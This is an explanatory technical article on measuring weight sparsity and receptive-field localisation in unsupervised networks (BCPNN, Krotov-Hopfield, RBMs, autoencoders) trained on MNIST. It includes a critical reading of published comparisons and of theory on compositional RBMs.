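Let w₁ to w_N be the weights of one unit, with N = 784 for MNIST. The simplest measure is the share of these weights that are exactly zero. It suits networks in which connections are removed, such as by a designer's limit on fan-in or by the rewiring in BCPNN. The share depends on whether the total includes all possible connections or only those the architecture permits. In Illing, Gerstner and Brea's network of local patches, for example, most of the possible weights were zero, but perhaps none of the permitted ones were.

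In networks trained by small adjustments, weights rarely land on exactly zero. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, call counting exact zeros unsuited to most practical cases, because a tiny value counts the same as a large one and a little noise removes every zero.

Researchers usually count a weight as zero if its size is below a threshold ε. The count depends on ε and on the overall scale of the weights. Tubiana and Monasson rejected this measure for their RBMs because the scale differed between networks and changed during training. They also tried a threshold that adapted to each network, but it was not accurate enough because hidden units in the same network had weights of very different sizes.

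They used the participation ratio instead, which needs no threshold. Divided by the number of weights, it is

P = (Σwᵢ²)² / (N Σwᵢ⁴)

If K of the N weights have the same size c and the rest are zero, the numerator is K²c⁴ and the denominator is NKc⁴, so P = K/N, the share of weights that are not zero. If the weights are unequal, P smoothly estimates the share that are large, so a low value means the weights are sparse.

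Hoyer's index compares the sum of the absolute weights with the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√N − Σ|wᵢ| / √Σwᵢ²) / (√N − 1)

It is 0 when all weights have the same size and 1 when only one weight is not zero.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Arrange the absolute weights from smallest to largest and call them a₁ to a_N, with sum A. Then

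Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (aₖ/A) × (N − k + ½)/N

The Gini index is 0 when all weights have the same size and approaches 1 when one weight makes up the entire total. For both this index and Hoyer's, a *high* value means sparse weights.

### Three vectors of 784 weights

Three artificial units show how these measures differ. The first has 78 weights of 1 and 706 of 0. The second has 78 weights of 1 and 706 of 0.05. The third has 784 random weights from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is how an untrained unit might look.

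| Measure | 78 of 1, 706 of 0 | 78 of 1, 706 of 0.05 | 784 from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share exactly zero | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Share smaller than 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| Share smaller than 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Participation ratio divided by N | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Hoyer's index | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Gini index | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

For the second unit, Σwᵢ² is 78 + 706 × 0.0025 = 79.77 and Σwᵢ⁴ is 78.004, so the participation ratio P is 79.77² / (784 × 78.004), or 0.104. The 706 small weights barely affect P because it depends on squares and fourth powers, and they contribute only 2% of the sum of squares. However, they make up 31% of the sum of absolute weights, which is why Hoyer's index and the Gini index fall noticeably. The small weights are also hard to see in a drawing. On a linear colour scale, a weight of 0.05 has a twentieth of the full colour, so the first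 two units look almost the same.

Whether the small weights matter depends on the input. If 150 of the pixels with small weights carry full ink, they add 7.5 to the unit's sum, as much as seven or eight of the large weights. The participation ratio is a good estimate of how many weights are large, but a low value does not mean the others are negligible in total.

The third unit shows that a ratio well below 1 need not come from learning. For weights drawn from a bell curve, the average fourth power is three times the square of the average square, so P is close to 1/3 whatever their scale. For weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, P is about 0.56. Tubiana and Monasson gave all their starting weights the same size, so their ratio began at exactly 1. The ratio of a network that starts from a bell curve begins near 1/3, so it can fall less during learning.

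The threshold count is much less stable. Shrinking the third unit's weights to a tenth of their size would raise the share smaller than 0.1 from 8% to 68%, but the unit's picture would not change, because it is drawn on its own scale.

### Hurley and Rickard's comparison

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, most of which come from the study of wealth. Moving part of a large value to a smaller one, without reversing their order, should lower sparsity ("Robin Hood"). Multiplying every value by the same factor should leave sparsity unchanged ("Scaling"). Adding the same amount to every value should lower it ("Rising Tide"), and joining a list of values to a copy of itself should leave it unchanged ("Cloning"). Sparsity should rise when one value grows very large ("Bill Gates") and when a zero is added to the list ("Babies").

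Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Hoyer's index fails only Cloning, which makes no practical difference when every unit has the same number of weights. The count of zeros meets only Scaling and Babies. It fails Robin Hood, for example, because [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] both contain one zero, although the second is more even.

The fifteen measures do not include the participation ratio, but they do include its reciprocal, without division by N. Hurley and Rickard found that this reciprocal, a form of kurtosis, fails Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies. Dividing the participation ratio by N makes it satisfy Cloning and Babies, because copying a vector doubles both the ratio and N, which leaves the quotient unchanged, and adding a zero raises only N, which lowers it. It still fails Robin Hood. When [0.3, 1, 2] becomes the more even [0.31, 0.99, 2], the participation ratio falls slightly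 from 1.523 to 1.518, as if the values had become sparser.

That defect is small, and the participation ratio is easier to interpret than the Gini index. A ratio of 0.10 means that roughly 78 of 784 weights are large, while a Gini index of 0.59 can't be converted to a count in this way. The Gini index is the safer choice for ranking units by sparsity. Reporting both would separate the first two units in the table, which the participation ratio alone does not.

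These measures apply to one unit, and a figure for a layer is usually an average, which can hide large differences between units. When Tubiana and Monasson added a standard penalty on the absolute weights, it barely affected some units and completely disconnected others from the image. A second form of penalty gave the same average ratio, about 0.036, but spread the sparsity more evenly over the units.

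### Why localisation needs its own measure

Hurley and Rickard also note that the order of the values doesn't affect any of the fifteen measures. The measures therefore don't show whether the nonzero weights in an image are grouped together or scattered. If a unit has 78 equal weights in a block of 6 by 13 pixels, moving them to random positions turns the block into scattered dots, but the number of zeros, the participation ratio, Hoyer's index and the Gini index all stay the same.

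Shuffling the pixels of every training image in the same fixed way does not hinder a fully connected network. The weights come out in the shuffled order, so the zero counts stay the same but the weight images look like speckle. Reversing the shuffle recovers the strokes. Zero counts therefore cannot show that a unit is localised. A weight image can show this only if the weights are drawn in the original pixel layout, which the network never received. Convolutional networks and networks with local patches are different because their wiring depends on the layout.

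A measure of localisation has to use the positions of the weights. One option comes from mechanics, where the radius of gyration describes how far an object's mass lies from its centre. Treat each squared weight as a mass, with qᵢ = wᵢ² / Σwⱼ². If rᵢ is the position of pixel i, the centre is c = Σqᵢrᵢ, and the radius is

R = √(Σ qᵢ |rᵢ − c|²)

For the block of 6 by 13 pixels, R is 4.1 pixels, rising to about 11.4 after a random shuffle. For a prototype with equal weights over the central 20 by 20 pixels, R is 8.2.

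One weakness of the radius is that it is larger for elongated shapes than for compact ones of the same area. A stroke 4 pixels wide and 20 long has a radius of 5.9, while a block of 8 by 10 pixels has a radius of 3.7. The radius also does not show whether the large weights are connected. A simple second check is to take the largest weights, as many as the participation ratio indicates, and find the share that belongs to the biggest group of touching pixels. The compact block scores 100%, and its shuffled version scores only a few per cent. The prototype also scores 100%, so only the radius distinguishes it from a localised feature.

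### Blank pixels at the border

A digit that fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels leaves at least 384 of the 784 pixels (49%) blank. The box's position varies between images, so some pixels in the margin occasionally contain ink and others never do. The weights on these pixels affect both tests but have almost no influence on how the network handles ordinary digits.

Whether the weight on an always-blank pixel goes to zero depends on the learning rule. In an autoencoder with separate encoder weights, each change to an incoming weight is proportional to the pixel's value. A weight on a pixel that is always zero therefore keeps its random starting value, unless the designer adds a rule that shrinks all weights. Krotov and Hopfield's rule has this shrinkage built in, so the weight decays towards zero. As a result, the same pixel adds to the count of zero weights in their network but not in an autoencoder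 without added shrinkage.

Pixels that are almost always blank make the difference larger. Krotov and Hopfield found that almost all units in a network trained with labels developed full-sized weights on these pixels, except on those blank in all 60,000 training images. They considered their unsupervised network's zero weights at the image border more natural, and added that someone could use the label-trained network's large border weights to construct images that fool it.

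The margin can also make a prototype look sparse. A unit with equal weights over the whole 20 by 20 box and zeros outside it has 49% zero weights and a participation ratio of 0.51, though it covers every pixel where a centred digit can have ink. In Tubiana and Monasson's RBMs, border pixels also had the weakest connections to the hidden layer, and central pixels had the strongest.

A researcher can reduce this distortion by counting only pixels that vary across the training images. For the unit with 78 equal weights, counting only the 400 pixels in the box raises the ratio from 0.10 to about 0.20. Numbers from two experiments are comparable only if both use the same set of pixels.

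The measure of localisation needs the same correction. The prototype's radius is 8.2, the same as expected when its weights are shuffled only within the box, so this comparison shows no localisation. Shuffling over the full frame raises the expected radius to 11.4, which makes the prototype seem partly localised.

Units sometimes learn the blank margin of an image as a feature. In *Making a Spiking Net Work*, Stratton, Wabnitz and colleagues (2022) built a network whose units communicate through brief pulses. In some versions, they gave each unit a constant extra input so that it could respond to the absence of a signal. On MNIST, some units then came to represent the blank edges of the images. Those units did not help to identify digits, accuracy fell slightly, and they left the constant input out of their MNIST network. Such a unit could have a compact weight image and many zeros and still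 be useless for recognising digits.

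## What did a direct comparison of four unsupervised networks find?

Both tests are easier to judge when several networks learn from the same data and have hidden layers of the same size. In 2020, Ravichandran and colleagues compared BCPNN, Krotov and Hopfield's competitive network, an RBM and an autoencoder in this way. They trained each network on MNIST with 3,000 hidden units and judged it by its weight images, its zero weights and a linear readout.

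The networks differed in most other respects. The RBM and the autoencoder trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), and Krotov and Hopfield's network trained for 1,000. BCPNN needed only five. The group kept the original settings for Krotov and Hopfield's network, except the layer size.

Labels also had a small influence on the hidden layers, although none of the learning rules uses them. The group chose the strength of the autoencoder's penalty on hidden activity and several of BCPNN's settings to maximise classification accuracy on 10,000 held-out training images.

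### Hypercolumns, minicolumns and log-probability weights

BCPNN's hidden layer consists of 30 modules called hypercolumns, each with 100 units called minicolumns, both named after structures in the cortex. A hypercolumn represents an attribute of the input, such as the orientation of an edge, and each of its minicolumns represents one possible value of that attribute. The activities within a hypercolumn add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Each pixel is also an attribute, with two possible values (ink or no ink), and its grey level gives the probability of ink.

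When a digit arrives, each hypercolumn has to work out how probable its 100 values are, given the pixels. An exact answer would need the probability of every combination of pixels, which is far too much to store. BCPNN simplifies the problem by assuming that the pixels are independent of one another, both overall and for any given value of the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x₁, …, x_N) = p(y) ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ, y) / (p(xᵢ) p(y))

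where y is one value of the hidden attribute, xᵢ is the value of pixel i and p(xᵢ, y) is the probability that the two occur together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x₁, …, x_N) = log p(y) + Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ, y) / (p(xᵢ) p(y))]

This is the usual weighted sum of a hidden unit. The bias is log p(y), and each weight is the logarithm of how often the pixel value and the active minicolumn occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. For example, if a pixel has ink in 20% of images and a minicolumn is active for 1% of them, they would coincide in 0.2% of images by chance. If they coincide in 0.8%, the weight is log 4, or about 1.39. If they coincide in only 0.05%, it is about −1.39, and at 0.2% it is zero.

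A softmax function then converts the sums within each hypercolumn into activities by taking the exponential of each sum and dividing it by the total of the exponentials. A minicolumn whose sum is 3 larger than another's is about 20 times as active. One minicolumn in each hypercolumn usually has nearly all the activity. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, measured this with entropy, which would be 0 if a single minicolumn were active and 4.60 if all 100 were equally active. The average on MNIST was 0.25, so about 30 of the 3,000 units are strongly active for a given digit.

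To learn, the network keeps running averages of the three probabilities. After each image, it moves the estimate for each unit slightly towards that unit's current activity, and the estimate of each joint probability slightly towards the product of the two units' activities. It then recalculates the weights. Each weight depends only on the two units it connects, and no error signal travels back through the network.

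A weight of zero between two connected units thus means that their activities are unrelated. Zero has a different meaning under other learning rules. Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) compared seven rules that calculate weights from the same kinds of counts in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*. Under the original Hebb rule, the weight is the joint probability, so it is zero when two units are never active together. BCPNN's rule gives such a pair a strongly negative weight. The same activity can produce different numbers of zeros under different rules. The benchmark measured how many patterns a network could store and recall. The two rules derived from Bayes' theorem, including BCPNN's, had the highest capacity in almost all conditions. The patterns were random, so this is evidence about memory and has little bearing on receptive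 fields.

Learning without labels creates a further difficulty because the network isn't given the correct hidden values. A minicolumn that happens to be slightly more active at the start attracts more images and becomes more active still, while others go unused. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2020), in *Learning representations in Bayesian Confidence Propagation neural networks*, countered this by multiplying each bias, which is the logarithm of a probability and therefore negative, by an adjustable gain. When a minicolumn's average activity drops well below its fair share of 1/100, the gain also becomes negative, which makes the bias positive and the minicolumn more active.

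### How the connections move

Each hypercolumn connects to about a tenth of the pixels, and all 100 of its minicolumns share those connections. The starting positions are random. Structural plasticity, named after the growth and loss of synapses in the brain, then moves the connections during training. It uses a score based on mutual information, a measure of how much the value of one variable tells about another:

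I = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers both values of the pixel and all 100 minicolumns. A pixel that never has ink has zero mutual information because its value is always the same. The network divides the mutual information, I, by one plus the number of hidden hypercolumns that already connect to the pixel. A pixel with mutual information of 0.3 and two connections scores 0.1, less than an unused pixel with mutual information of 0.2. This division makes the hypercolumns less likely to all connect to the same few pixels.

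Each hypercolumn then drops its active connection with the lowest score and activates the silent one with the highest. Silent connections pass no signal to the hypercolumn, but the network must still track their probabilities to score them, so the zero weights don't remove the work of collecting statistics during training. In the four-network comparison, the group allowed 16 swaps per epoch.

The connections gather into patches, even though the score doesn't use pixel positions, because neighbouring pixels in a digit tend to have similar values. Once a hypercolumn's minicolumns distinguish between different patterns in a few pixels, the pixels next to them also carry information about which minicolumn is active. An isolated connection elsewhere usually carries less, so the hypercolumn replaces it with one to a pixel next to those it already uses. In the 2024 study, Ravichandran and colleagues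 found that the patches stopped changing noticeably after about 5,000 training images, less than a tenth of one epoch.

### Weight images, zeros and accuracy

The four networks produced clearly different weight images. The RBM's and the autoencoder's were highly localised and together covered the frame. Krotov and Hopfield's network produced weight images that resembled whole images. BCPNN's hypercolumns had localised patches, and the minicolumns inside them had lines and strokes.

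| Network | Zero weights | Weight images | Readout accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPNN | About 90% | Lines and strokes within a patch | 98.31% |
| Krotov–Hopfield | Far fewer | Whole images | 97.39% |
| RBM | Far fewer | Highly localised | 97.67% |
| Autoencoder | Far fewer | Highly localised | 97.78% |

Ravichandran and colleagues called BCPNN's representation a "hybrid" because it is distributed across the 30 hypercolumns but local within each one. They described the minicolumns' weight images as prototypes of what appears in the patch.

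This description makes the distinction between strokes and prototypes less clear. The 2024 study includes a proof that a single hypercolumn learns by following the steps of a standard clustering method, applied to the pixels it connects to. A window of about 78 pixels usually contains only a short piece of a digit, so clustering its contents gives average pieces, which look like strokes. BCPNN's features are therefore small partly because the designers limited the number of connections. With access to every pixel, the same learning rule would probably produce features closer to whole digits.

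There is also some evidence that the minicolumns respond to the features shown in their pictures. In the 2024 study, Ravichandran and colleagues picked three hypercolumns at random and four minicolumns from each, then collected all the test images that raised a minicolumn's activity above 0.9. The images for each minicolumn consistently had the same feature inside the patch, though they could differ outside it. This is a stronger check than looking at weights alone, but it covers only 12 minicolumns.

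The accuracies in the table are hard to interpret because BCPNN's score changed between versions of the paper. Its 98.31% comes from an April 2021 revision. The original version gave 97.77%, with the same scores for the other three networks. With that original score, BCPNN was significantly better than Krotov and Hopfield's network (p = 0.02) but not significantly different from the RBM (p = 0.28) or the autoencoder (p = 0.30). The revision put BCPNN about half a point (53 test images) ahead of the autoencoder, while its share of zero weights changed little.

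Details of training and the readout can shift a score by at least as much. Krotov and Hopfield had reported 98.54% for their own network, 1.15 points more than it scored here. That gap is wider than the range in the table. The group suggested that differences in layer size and the function applied to the hidden activities could explain the gap. Earlier in 2020, Ravichandran and colleagues had obtained only 96.49% from a BCPNN layer of the same size, using a classifier built on BCPNN's own learning rule and a slightly different training procedure.

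The RBM and the autoencoder also improved in the 2024 study, reaching 98.2% and 98.3%, still with 3,000 hidden units, after the group changed how it trained them. For the autoencoder, the changes included a different measure of reconstruction error and smaller batches of images. Its new score is practically the same as BCPNN's 98.31%. The ranking in the table is therefore weak evidence that any one kind of weight image, or a large number of zeros, makes digits easier to classify.

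The revised comparison also included Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. In the 2024 study, BCPNN scored 88.9% on it, the RBM 88.3% and the autoencoder 87.6%, compared with 83.5% for a readout on the raw pixels. By then BCPNN had 40,000 hidden units and the other two still had 3,000, so its readout had about 13 times as many inputs.

### Where the zeros came from

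Most of BCPNN's zero weights result from the connection density its designers set, although a count of zeros would put it far ahead of the other networks. In the original version of the comparison, that density was 10%, which leaves 90% of the possible weights at zero, the same share the group reported for the trained network. In the revised version, the density was 8%, which leaves 92% at zero.

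A BCPNN hypercolumn swaps connections during training without changing how many it has. Its receptive field changes from scattered dots to a compact patch, but the number of missing connections stays the same, so the count of zero weights does not reflect this learning.

The zeros also result from fewer separate choices than their number implies. At a density of 10%, the layer has about 2.1 million zero weights, but all 100 minicolumns in a hypercolumn lack the same connections, so learning determines only which 78 or so pixels each of the 30 hypercolumns connects to.

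The group's more recent work limits the number of connections to save resources. *Embedded FPGA Acceleration of Brain-Like Neural Networks* (Al Hafiz, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for small, low-power devices. Users set the number of active and silent connections to suit the computing and communication capacity available. For MNIST, the researchers chose 64 active connections per hypercolumn, about 8% of the pixels, and 64 silent ones as possible replacements. *A Reconfigurable Stream-Based FPGA Accelerator for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (Al Hafiz, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster version for data centres, in which users can switch structural plasticity on or off. In both designs, a high share of zeros is a reasonable way to save resources, but it is set by the specification and is little evidence of what the network has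 learned.

The RBM and the autoencoder had no limit on fan-in, but they still learned localised weight images, with far fewer zero weights than BCPNN. A layer can therefore pass the receptive-field test while doing poorly on the zero-weight test. The comparison cannot show how much either property contributes to accuracy, because the four networks also differ in their learning rules, activation functions and length of training.

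### Holding the number of connections fixed

The 2024 study contains a better experiment for this purpose. Ravichandran and colleagues trained BCPNN with each hypercolumn connected to 78 of the 784 pixels and varied only where the connections went. In the first condition, the connections stayed at their random starting positions. In the second, each hypercolumn was connected to a predefined square of 9 by 9 pixels, which gives 81 connections, close enough to 78 for a fair comparison. In the third, structural plasticity moved the connections. In all three, the network learned the weights on the existing connections, and the researchers measured the result with a linear readout.

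Besides MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the group used two sets of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. SVHN shows house numbers, and CIFAR-10 shows ten kinds of animals and vehicles. BCPNN needs inputs with discrete values, so the group converted these photographs in three ways. One used filters that respond to edges in brightness alone, another used filters that respond to edges in brightness and colour, and the third sorted the values at each input into clusters.

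| Dataset and type of input | Random connections | Fixed patches | Learned connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| SVHN, brightness edges | 76.5% | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| SVHN, colour edges | 81.0% | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| SVHN, clusters | 76.9% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness edges | 46.3% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, colour edges | 53.3% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
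| CIFAR-10, clusters | 53.8% | 56.0% | 60.2% |

The number of missing connections is almost the same in all three columns, so it cannot explain the differences between them. On MNIST, where about 90% of the possible weights are zero in each network, moving from random to learned connections cuts the error rate from 3.7% to 1.4%. On the photographs, the gain ranges from 2.6 to 7.9 percentage points.

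The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much localisation matters. A readout on the raw MNIST pixels scored 91.3% in this study. Hidden units with random connections, whose receptive fields are scattered dots, improved on that by 5.0 points, about two-thirds of the 7.3 points gained with learned connections. On Fashion-MNIST the share was smaller, at 2.1 of 5.4 points.

Fixed patches do better than random connections in seven of the eight rows, which supports the view that localised receptive fields help with images. The exception is SVHN with colour edges, where random connections are ahead by 1.5 points. In the rows that use edge filters, random connections still get some local information, because each filter already combines the pixels in a small neighbourhood.

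On MNIST, the blank margin complicates the comparison. Random connections fall anywhere in the frame, so about 38 of the 78 land outside the central 20 by 20 pixels, where they carry little or no information. These wasted connections may explain some of the 2.2-point gap between random connections and fixed patches, and the scattering of the useful connections may explain the rest. Restricting the random connections to pixels that often have ink would separate the two effects. Wasted connections are unlikely to be the full explanation in general, since fixed patches also usually do better on the photographs, which have no blank margin.

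Fixed and learned patches are both localised, so the difference between them reflects something other than localisation. The difference is only 0.1 points on MNIST but reaches 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 with colour edges. The group suggested that learned patches do better because they cluster near the centre of the image, where the object usually is. Their shapes can also adapt to the data, while fixed patches are always squares. For these datasets, choosing informative positions sometimes mattered more than having a compact receptive field.

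The group also compared learned and random connections on three datasets whose inputs have no spatial layout, two describing molecules and one describing computer files that may be malicious. Learned connections scored slightly higher on all three, but the differences were about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. On the files, learned connections scored 93.5% and random ones 93.4%, with standard deviations of about 0.3. Rewiring clearly helps with images, but the evidence that it helps with other kinds of data is weak.

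Across all 11 comparisons, learned connections beat random ones (reported p < 0.001). The test treats the comparisons as independent, but six of them come from two sets of photographs. If each of the seven datasets were counted once and learned connections won every time, the same test would give p = 0.016. The result still favours structural plasticity, but with less certainty than the published value implies.

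### How many connections are best?

In a separate experiment, Ravichandran and colleagues let the connections move but varied their number from 1% to 50% of the inputs. Accuracy peaked between these extremes, at around 50 connections per hypercolumn on MNIST and mostly between 50 and 200 across the datasets, so more zeros did not always mean better features.

In a network with 784 inputs, a hypercolumn with 50 connections has 94% of its possible weights at zero, and one with 200 connections has 74%. A hypercolumn with only eight connections has 99% zeros, but it receives too little of the image to distinguish many patterns. The best number of connections also depends on the architecture and the data, so there is no general threshold for a good share of zero weights. The experiment tested densities only up to 50%, so it did not include a fully connected BCPNN, which would have been the most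 direct comparison with the RBM and the autoencoder.

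## Does the share of zero weights rise or fall as features form?

Designers fix the number of zero weights in BCPNN. An ordinary RBM connects every pixel to every hidden unit, so training can change that number. Two statistical-physics studies of RBMs on MNIST found changes in opposite directions. In Tubiana and Monasson's network, most weights shrank towards zero as strokes appeared. Huang's *Role of zero synapses in unsupervised feature learning* (2018) found that zero weights became rarer as the picture of a digit took shape.

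### The energy function

An RBM gives every combination of pixel values v and hidden activities h a number called its energy:

E(v, h) = −Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ U(hⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between pixel i and hidden unit j, gᵢ makes ink at pixel i more or less likely, and U sets how much energy each level of hidden activity adds. The combination has probability e^(−E)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all combinations, so lower energy means higher probability. A positive weight lowers the energy when its pixel has ink and its hidden unit is active, which makes the two more likely to occur together.

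Tubiana and Monasson used rectified units, for which U(h) = h²/2 + θh and h cannot be negative. If an image gives a unit the weighted sum I, the energy is lowest at h = max(0, I − θ). θ is therefore a threshold, and a unit whose weighted sum is below it is most likely to be silent.

If θ is zero and h can also be negative, the units are linear. The RBM then gives images the same probabilities as a Hopfield network, an older model of memory in which the weight images are the stored memories. Such a network captures only relationships between pairs of pixels. According to *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, it fits MNIST less well than RBMs with rectified or on-off hidden units.

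### Sparse weights without a penalty

Tubiana and Monasson turned each MNIST pixel into black or white and trained 400 rectified units for 200 epochs. Every weight started at the same size, about 0.011, with a random sign. Nothing in the training favoured small weights or small features.

During training, the estimated share of non-zero weights fell from 1 to about 0.1, while the sum of a unit's squared weights rose from 0.1 to about 7. If 78 equal weights, about a tenth of the unit's total, made up that sum, each would be about 0.3, or 26 times its starting size. Training therefore made a small group of weights much larger and left the rest small by comparison, and the large weights formed strokes.

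For a typical generated digit, the trained network had about 240 silent units, about 140 weakly active units and 20 strongly active ones. Tubiana and Monasson counted the strongly active units using a version of the participation ratio based on cubes instead of squares, to keep the weak activities from inflating the count.

They also checked whether the network had memorised its training set. Starting from each MNIST digit, they changed pixels to raise the image's probability until they could raise it no further. The search ended about seven pixels away from the original for both training and test digits.

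### One pattern, many weak units or a combination of strokes

A trained RBM is too complicated to analyse exactly, so Tubiana and Monasson studied networks with random weights. In a network with N pixels, each weight is +1/√N with probability p/2, −1/√N with probability p/2, and otherwise zero. So p is the share of non-zero weights, which the participation ratio estimates in a trained network. These networks fall into one of three regimes, depending on p, the threshold, the pixel biases and the number of hidden units.

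In the ferromagnetic regime, a single hidden unit is strongly active and the image looks like that unit's weight image, as with a prototype. In the spin-glass regime, all the units are weakly active without coordination, and no single unit's weight image explains the image. In the compositional regime, many units are strongly active at once, though still a small part of the layer, and the image combines their features. This regime appears only when p is small.

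Dense features interfere with one another. Suppose two hidden units with randomly signed weights are active in a network with 784 pixels. If every weight is non-zero, both units influence all 784 pixels, and their weights have opposite signs at about 392 of them. The image cannot match both units at those pixels, so one unit tends to dominate. If only a tenth of the weights are non-zero, each unit influences about 78 pixels. The two units share about eight of these, and their weights have opposite signs at about four, so the image can match nearly all the non-zero weights of both units.

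Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, express the same effect as a formula. For a simplified network with two hidden units, they expand the logarithm of the probability of the activities h₁ and h₂. The expansion includes the term

−½ (Σᵢ wᵢ₁²wᵢ₂²) h₁²h₂²

which makes it unlikely for both units to be strongly active. A pixel contributes to this term only if both units have a weight on it. When p falls from 1 to 0.1 and the non-zero weights keep their size, the sum falls to about a hundredth. The term that encourages a single unit to be active, ½(Σᵢ wᵢ²)h², falls only to a tenth. Sparse weights therefore weaken competition between units much more than they weaken each unit's own activity. The expansion is accurate only for small weights or activities, so it explains the tendency but cannot locate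 the boundaries between regimes.

The inactive units can also interfere. Even when a unit's stroke is missing from the image, its weighted sum is rarely zero, because some of its weights fall on ink by chance. In a network of linear units, hundreds of these small sums feed back to the pixels as noise. Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025) recall in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that a Hopfield network with dense patterns fails once it stores more than about 0.14 patterns per pixel. For 784 pixels, that limit is about 110 patterns, far below the 400 hidden units in the MNIST network. Rectified units avoid the problem because a high enough threshold silences units with small sums. Sparse weights also help, because they make the chance sums smaller, so a lower threshold is enough.

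### More zeros, more active units

In the compositional regime, Tubiana and Monasson's theory predicts that the number of strongly active units, L, is inversely proportional to the share of non-zero weights:

L ≈ ℓ/p

If L units are active and each has non-zero weights on a share p of the pixels, an average pixel receives input from ℓ = Lp of them. In the theory, the value of ℓ with the lowest energy does not change as p becomes very small, so smaller strokes require more strokes per image. If p falls from 0.1 to 0.036, for instance, the number of active strokes should rise by a factor of about 2.8.

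To test this, they needed RBMs with different values of p, so they added a penalty to the training objective:

(λ/x) Σⱼ (Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|)ˣ

The standard penalty (x = 1) pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, λ, and had affected the units very unevenly. With x = 2, the force is λ times the sum of the unit's absolute weights, so it is stronger on strongly connected units, and weakly connected ones keep some nonzero weights. Tubiana and Monasson therefore used x = 2 or 3.

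Tubiana and Monasson trained around 100 RBMs, and the number of active units varied inversely with p over a tenfold range, as predicted. This inverse relationship is the most convincing part of the result. The height of the curve is weaker evidence because they adjusted the theory to the data. They set the pixel bias so that the average amount of ink matched MNIST, and chose the threshold using the largest observed value of Lp, about 1.5. The biases and thresholds in the trained networks varied so widely that they covered all three regimes. The theory also misjudged how strongly the active units matched the image until Tubiana and Monasson allowed central pixels to have more connections than border pixels.

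Weight sparsity and activity sparsity can change in opposite directions, which separates them more sharply than the usual arguments for sparse features do. When a network moves from the spin-glass regime to the compositional one, its weights become sparse and more of its units fall silent. Within the compositional regime, however, making the weights still sparser increases the number of active units.

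Di Sarra and colleagues write that later researchers extended the theory to on-off hidden units and less artificial weight distributions. They also describe an RBM in the compositional regime that identified about 200 groups of cells in recordings from larval zebrafish, each group in a particular part of the brain. Recent work still cites this regime as the one in which RBMs with rectified units perform best (e.g. di Sarra and Roudi, 2026, *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*).

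Researchers now often add the penalty to make the weights readable. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, applied one to RBMs trained on 20 families of real proteins, partly because sparse weights are easier to interpret biologically. They also used sparsity as one criterion for choosing which units to display, so the displayed units are more readable than an average sample would be. Even so, one of the five units they showed for the Kunitz domain, a family of protein segments, had weights spread along much of the sequence. It responded to a group of closely related sequences, much as a prototype does.

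### Are the small weights dispensable?

An estimated non-zero share of 0.1 may not mean that 90% of the weights can be deleted. In *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Díaz-Faloh and Mulet (2025) deleted weights from RBMs that also had 784 pixels and 400 hidden units. They trained the networks on MNIST in the ordinary way, set the smallest weights to zero, and generated digits without further training. The digits had already lost variety when 20% to 30% of the weights were gone, and their quality collapsed when about half were gone.

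This is only indirect evidence about Tubiana and Monasson's network, because the training procedures differed and Díaz-Faloh and Mulet didn't report a participation ratio. But it suggests that the small weights, which contribute little to the participation ratio, matter collectively even when each has little effect on its own.

The networks performed much better when the zeros were present from the start. Díaz-Faloh and Mulet chose up to 80% of the weights at random and held them at zero throughout training. The networks still generated good digits, only slightly lower in quality. They also did better than networks that had the same share of weights removed later and were then retrained.

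### A single unit with three possible weights

Huang's RBM has only one hidden unit, and each of its weights must be −1, 0 or 1. The pixels and the hidden unit s take the values −1 and 1, and the probability of a combination is proportional to

exp[(β/√N) s Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ]

The constant β is an inverse temperature. The pixels and the hidden unit are nearly independent when β is low and depend strongly on each other when it is high.

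Huang used Bayes' rule to work out how probable each setting of the weights is, given M training images, instead of adjusting the weights in small steps. There are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible settings, so an approximate algorithm estimates the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 separately for each weight. With no images, all three values are equally probable, so the expected share of zeros is one third.

Adding images reduces the share of zero weights. With a mixture of images of the digits 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the weights had no visible structure when there were only a few images. At around 100 images, a shape began to appear and the share of zeros dropped abruptly. When Huang used only images of the digit 0, a rough shape appeared at about 64 images and a clear one at 512. At 512 images, only 4.2% of the weights were zero, equivalent to about 33 pixels. These zeros lay along the outline of the digit, between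 the regions of positive and negative weights.

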